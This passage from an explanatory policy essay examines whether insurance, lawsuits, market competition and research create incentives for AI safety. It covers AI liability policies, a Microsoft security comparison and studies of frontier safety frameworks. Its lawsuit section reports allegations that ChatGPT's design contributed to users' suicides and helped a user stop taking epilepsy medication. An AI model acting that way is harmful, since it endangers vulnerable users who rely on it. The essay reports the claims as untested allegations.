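Some specialist insurers attach conditions to their coverage. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a policy from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company that is tied to an audit and covers up to $50 million. Policies of this size may influence businesses that use AI, but they are small compared with a leading developer's risks. CSIS reports that OpenAI's coverage is limited to roughly $300 million.

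Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurance will make AI safer, because it did little for computer security. In 2012, US officials hoped that insurers would identify the best protections and give discounts to companies that used them. Instead, most insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry. They relied on questionnaires, which could show that a company used multifactor authentication but not that it had forgotten some old accounts. Russian hackers got into Microsoft's corporate e-mail through such an account. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

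Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, because insurers have little data on past harms and even developers disagree about which safeguards work. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more optimistic and credits insurers with helping to make multifactor authentication standard. The two accounts are compatible because insurers can spread a simple measure that they know works but are much worse at judging a complicated system. AI safety has few measures as simple as multifactor authentication.

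Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers could help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a product's customers, since competition does little to prevent these. Trout favors a law that would lead the major AI developers to form a specialized insurer, ideally one they own jointly. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, which would give it a reason to check their safeguards. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but acknowledges that such an insurer is unlikely to form unless the law requires it.

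### What courts have made companies pay for

Lawsuits over harm to users are increasing. In 2026, a mother sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, 2026). In October, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against the company, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Another family alleges that ChatGPT helped their daughter stop taking epilepsy medication before she died, a claim no court has tested (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). Even unproven, these allegations give OpenAI a financial reason to prevent harm to its own users.

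Lawsuits can cost AI companies a lot of money. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Authors could show that Anthropic had copied their books, but victims of an attack might never learn which model had helped the attacker.

Lawmakers have mostly not made such cases easier. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have made some developers liable for harm, and the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that California's later law, SB 53, doesn't focus on liability. The courts therefore put the most pressure on companies over harms with an identifiable victim, and much less over the catastrophes that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent.

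### Dominant sellers and close rivals

When Microsoft halted work on Windows in 2002, its customers had few practical alternatives. Anderson explains that replacing software is expensive, so customers who have built their business around one product tend to stay. He argues that this makes speed important while companies are still competing to become the standard, so a policy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is rational. Microsoft took security seriously only after it had won the market for PC operating systems, so today's AI companies may have more in common with the Microsoft of the early 1990s than with the Microsoft of 2002.

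Microsoft's later history supports this, since the company rejected Harris's warnings while it was trying to catch up with Amazon in cloud computing. Its leaders and products had also changed by then, so its market position may not fully explain the decision.

Close competition can help safety if customers care about safety, because they can leave an unsafe supplier more easily. Pescatore's advice to stop using Microsoft's web server was a serious threat because customers could switch to another company's. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that an AI company doesn't need a monopoly to slow down. But OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, and Anthropic's delay came soon after OpenAI had lost time. Neither company has yet shown that it would accept a long delay while its rivals continued at full speed.

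### What researchers have tested

Recent research that applies lessons from older industries to AI relies more on argument than on testing. Kroll and colleagues use past disasters to argue that AI is less novel than many people assume. In one example, Boeing told regulators that a system's success in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe for the 737 MAX, although the two versions differed in important ways. AI developers take a similar risk when they reuse an older model's safety assessment. The comparison is useful, but Kroll and colleagues did not test their conclusions inside AI companies.

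*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published policies of 12 developers against detailed criteria. Eight scored 10% or lower on risk culture, which shows that most of them wrote very little about it. Their actual cultures may be better or worse than their policies suggest.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses a simulation that can test measures borrowed from clinical trials and aviation, such as independent evaluation and mandatory disclosure. The paper cautions that AI changes quickly and that people agree less about what to measure in AI than in a drug or an aircraft. Its simulation, like the one of Rasmussen's theory, is weak evidence of how real companies would behave.

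Barkett and colleagues compare AI companies with the organizations behind Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX. They acknowledge that weaker policies and the departure of safety researchers could be signs either of drift or of companies learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two, they suggest checking whether companies revise their safety policies after new evidence about risk or after moves by competitors. Anthropic's decision to relax its security standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4 looks more like drift, but a fair test would need to cover every revision by every major developer, and nobody has published such a test.
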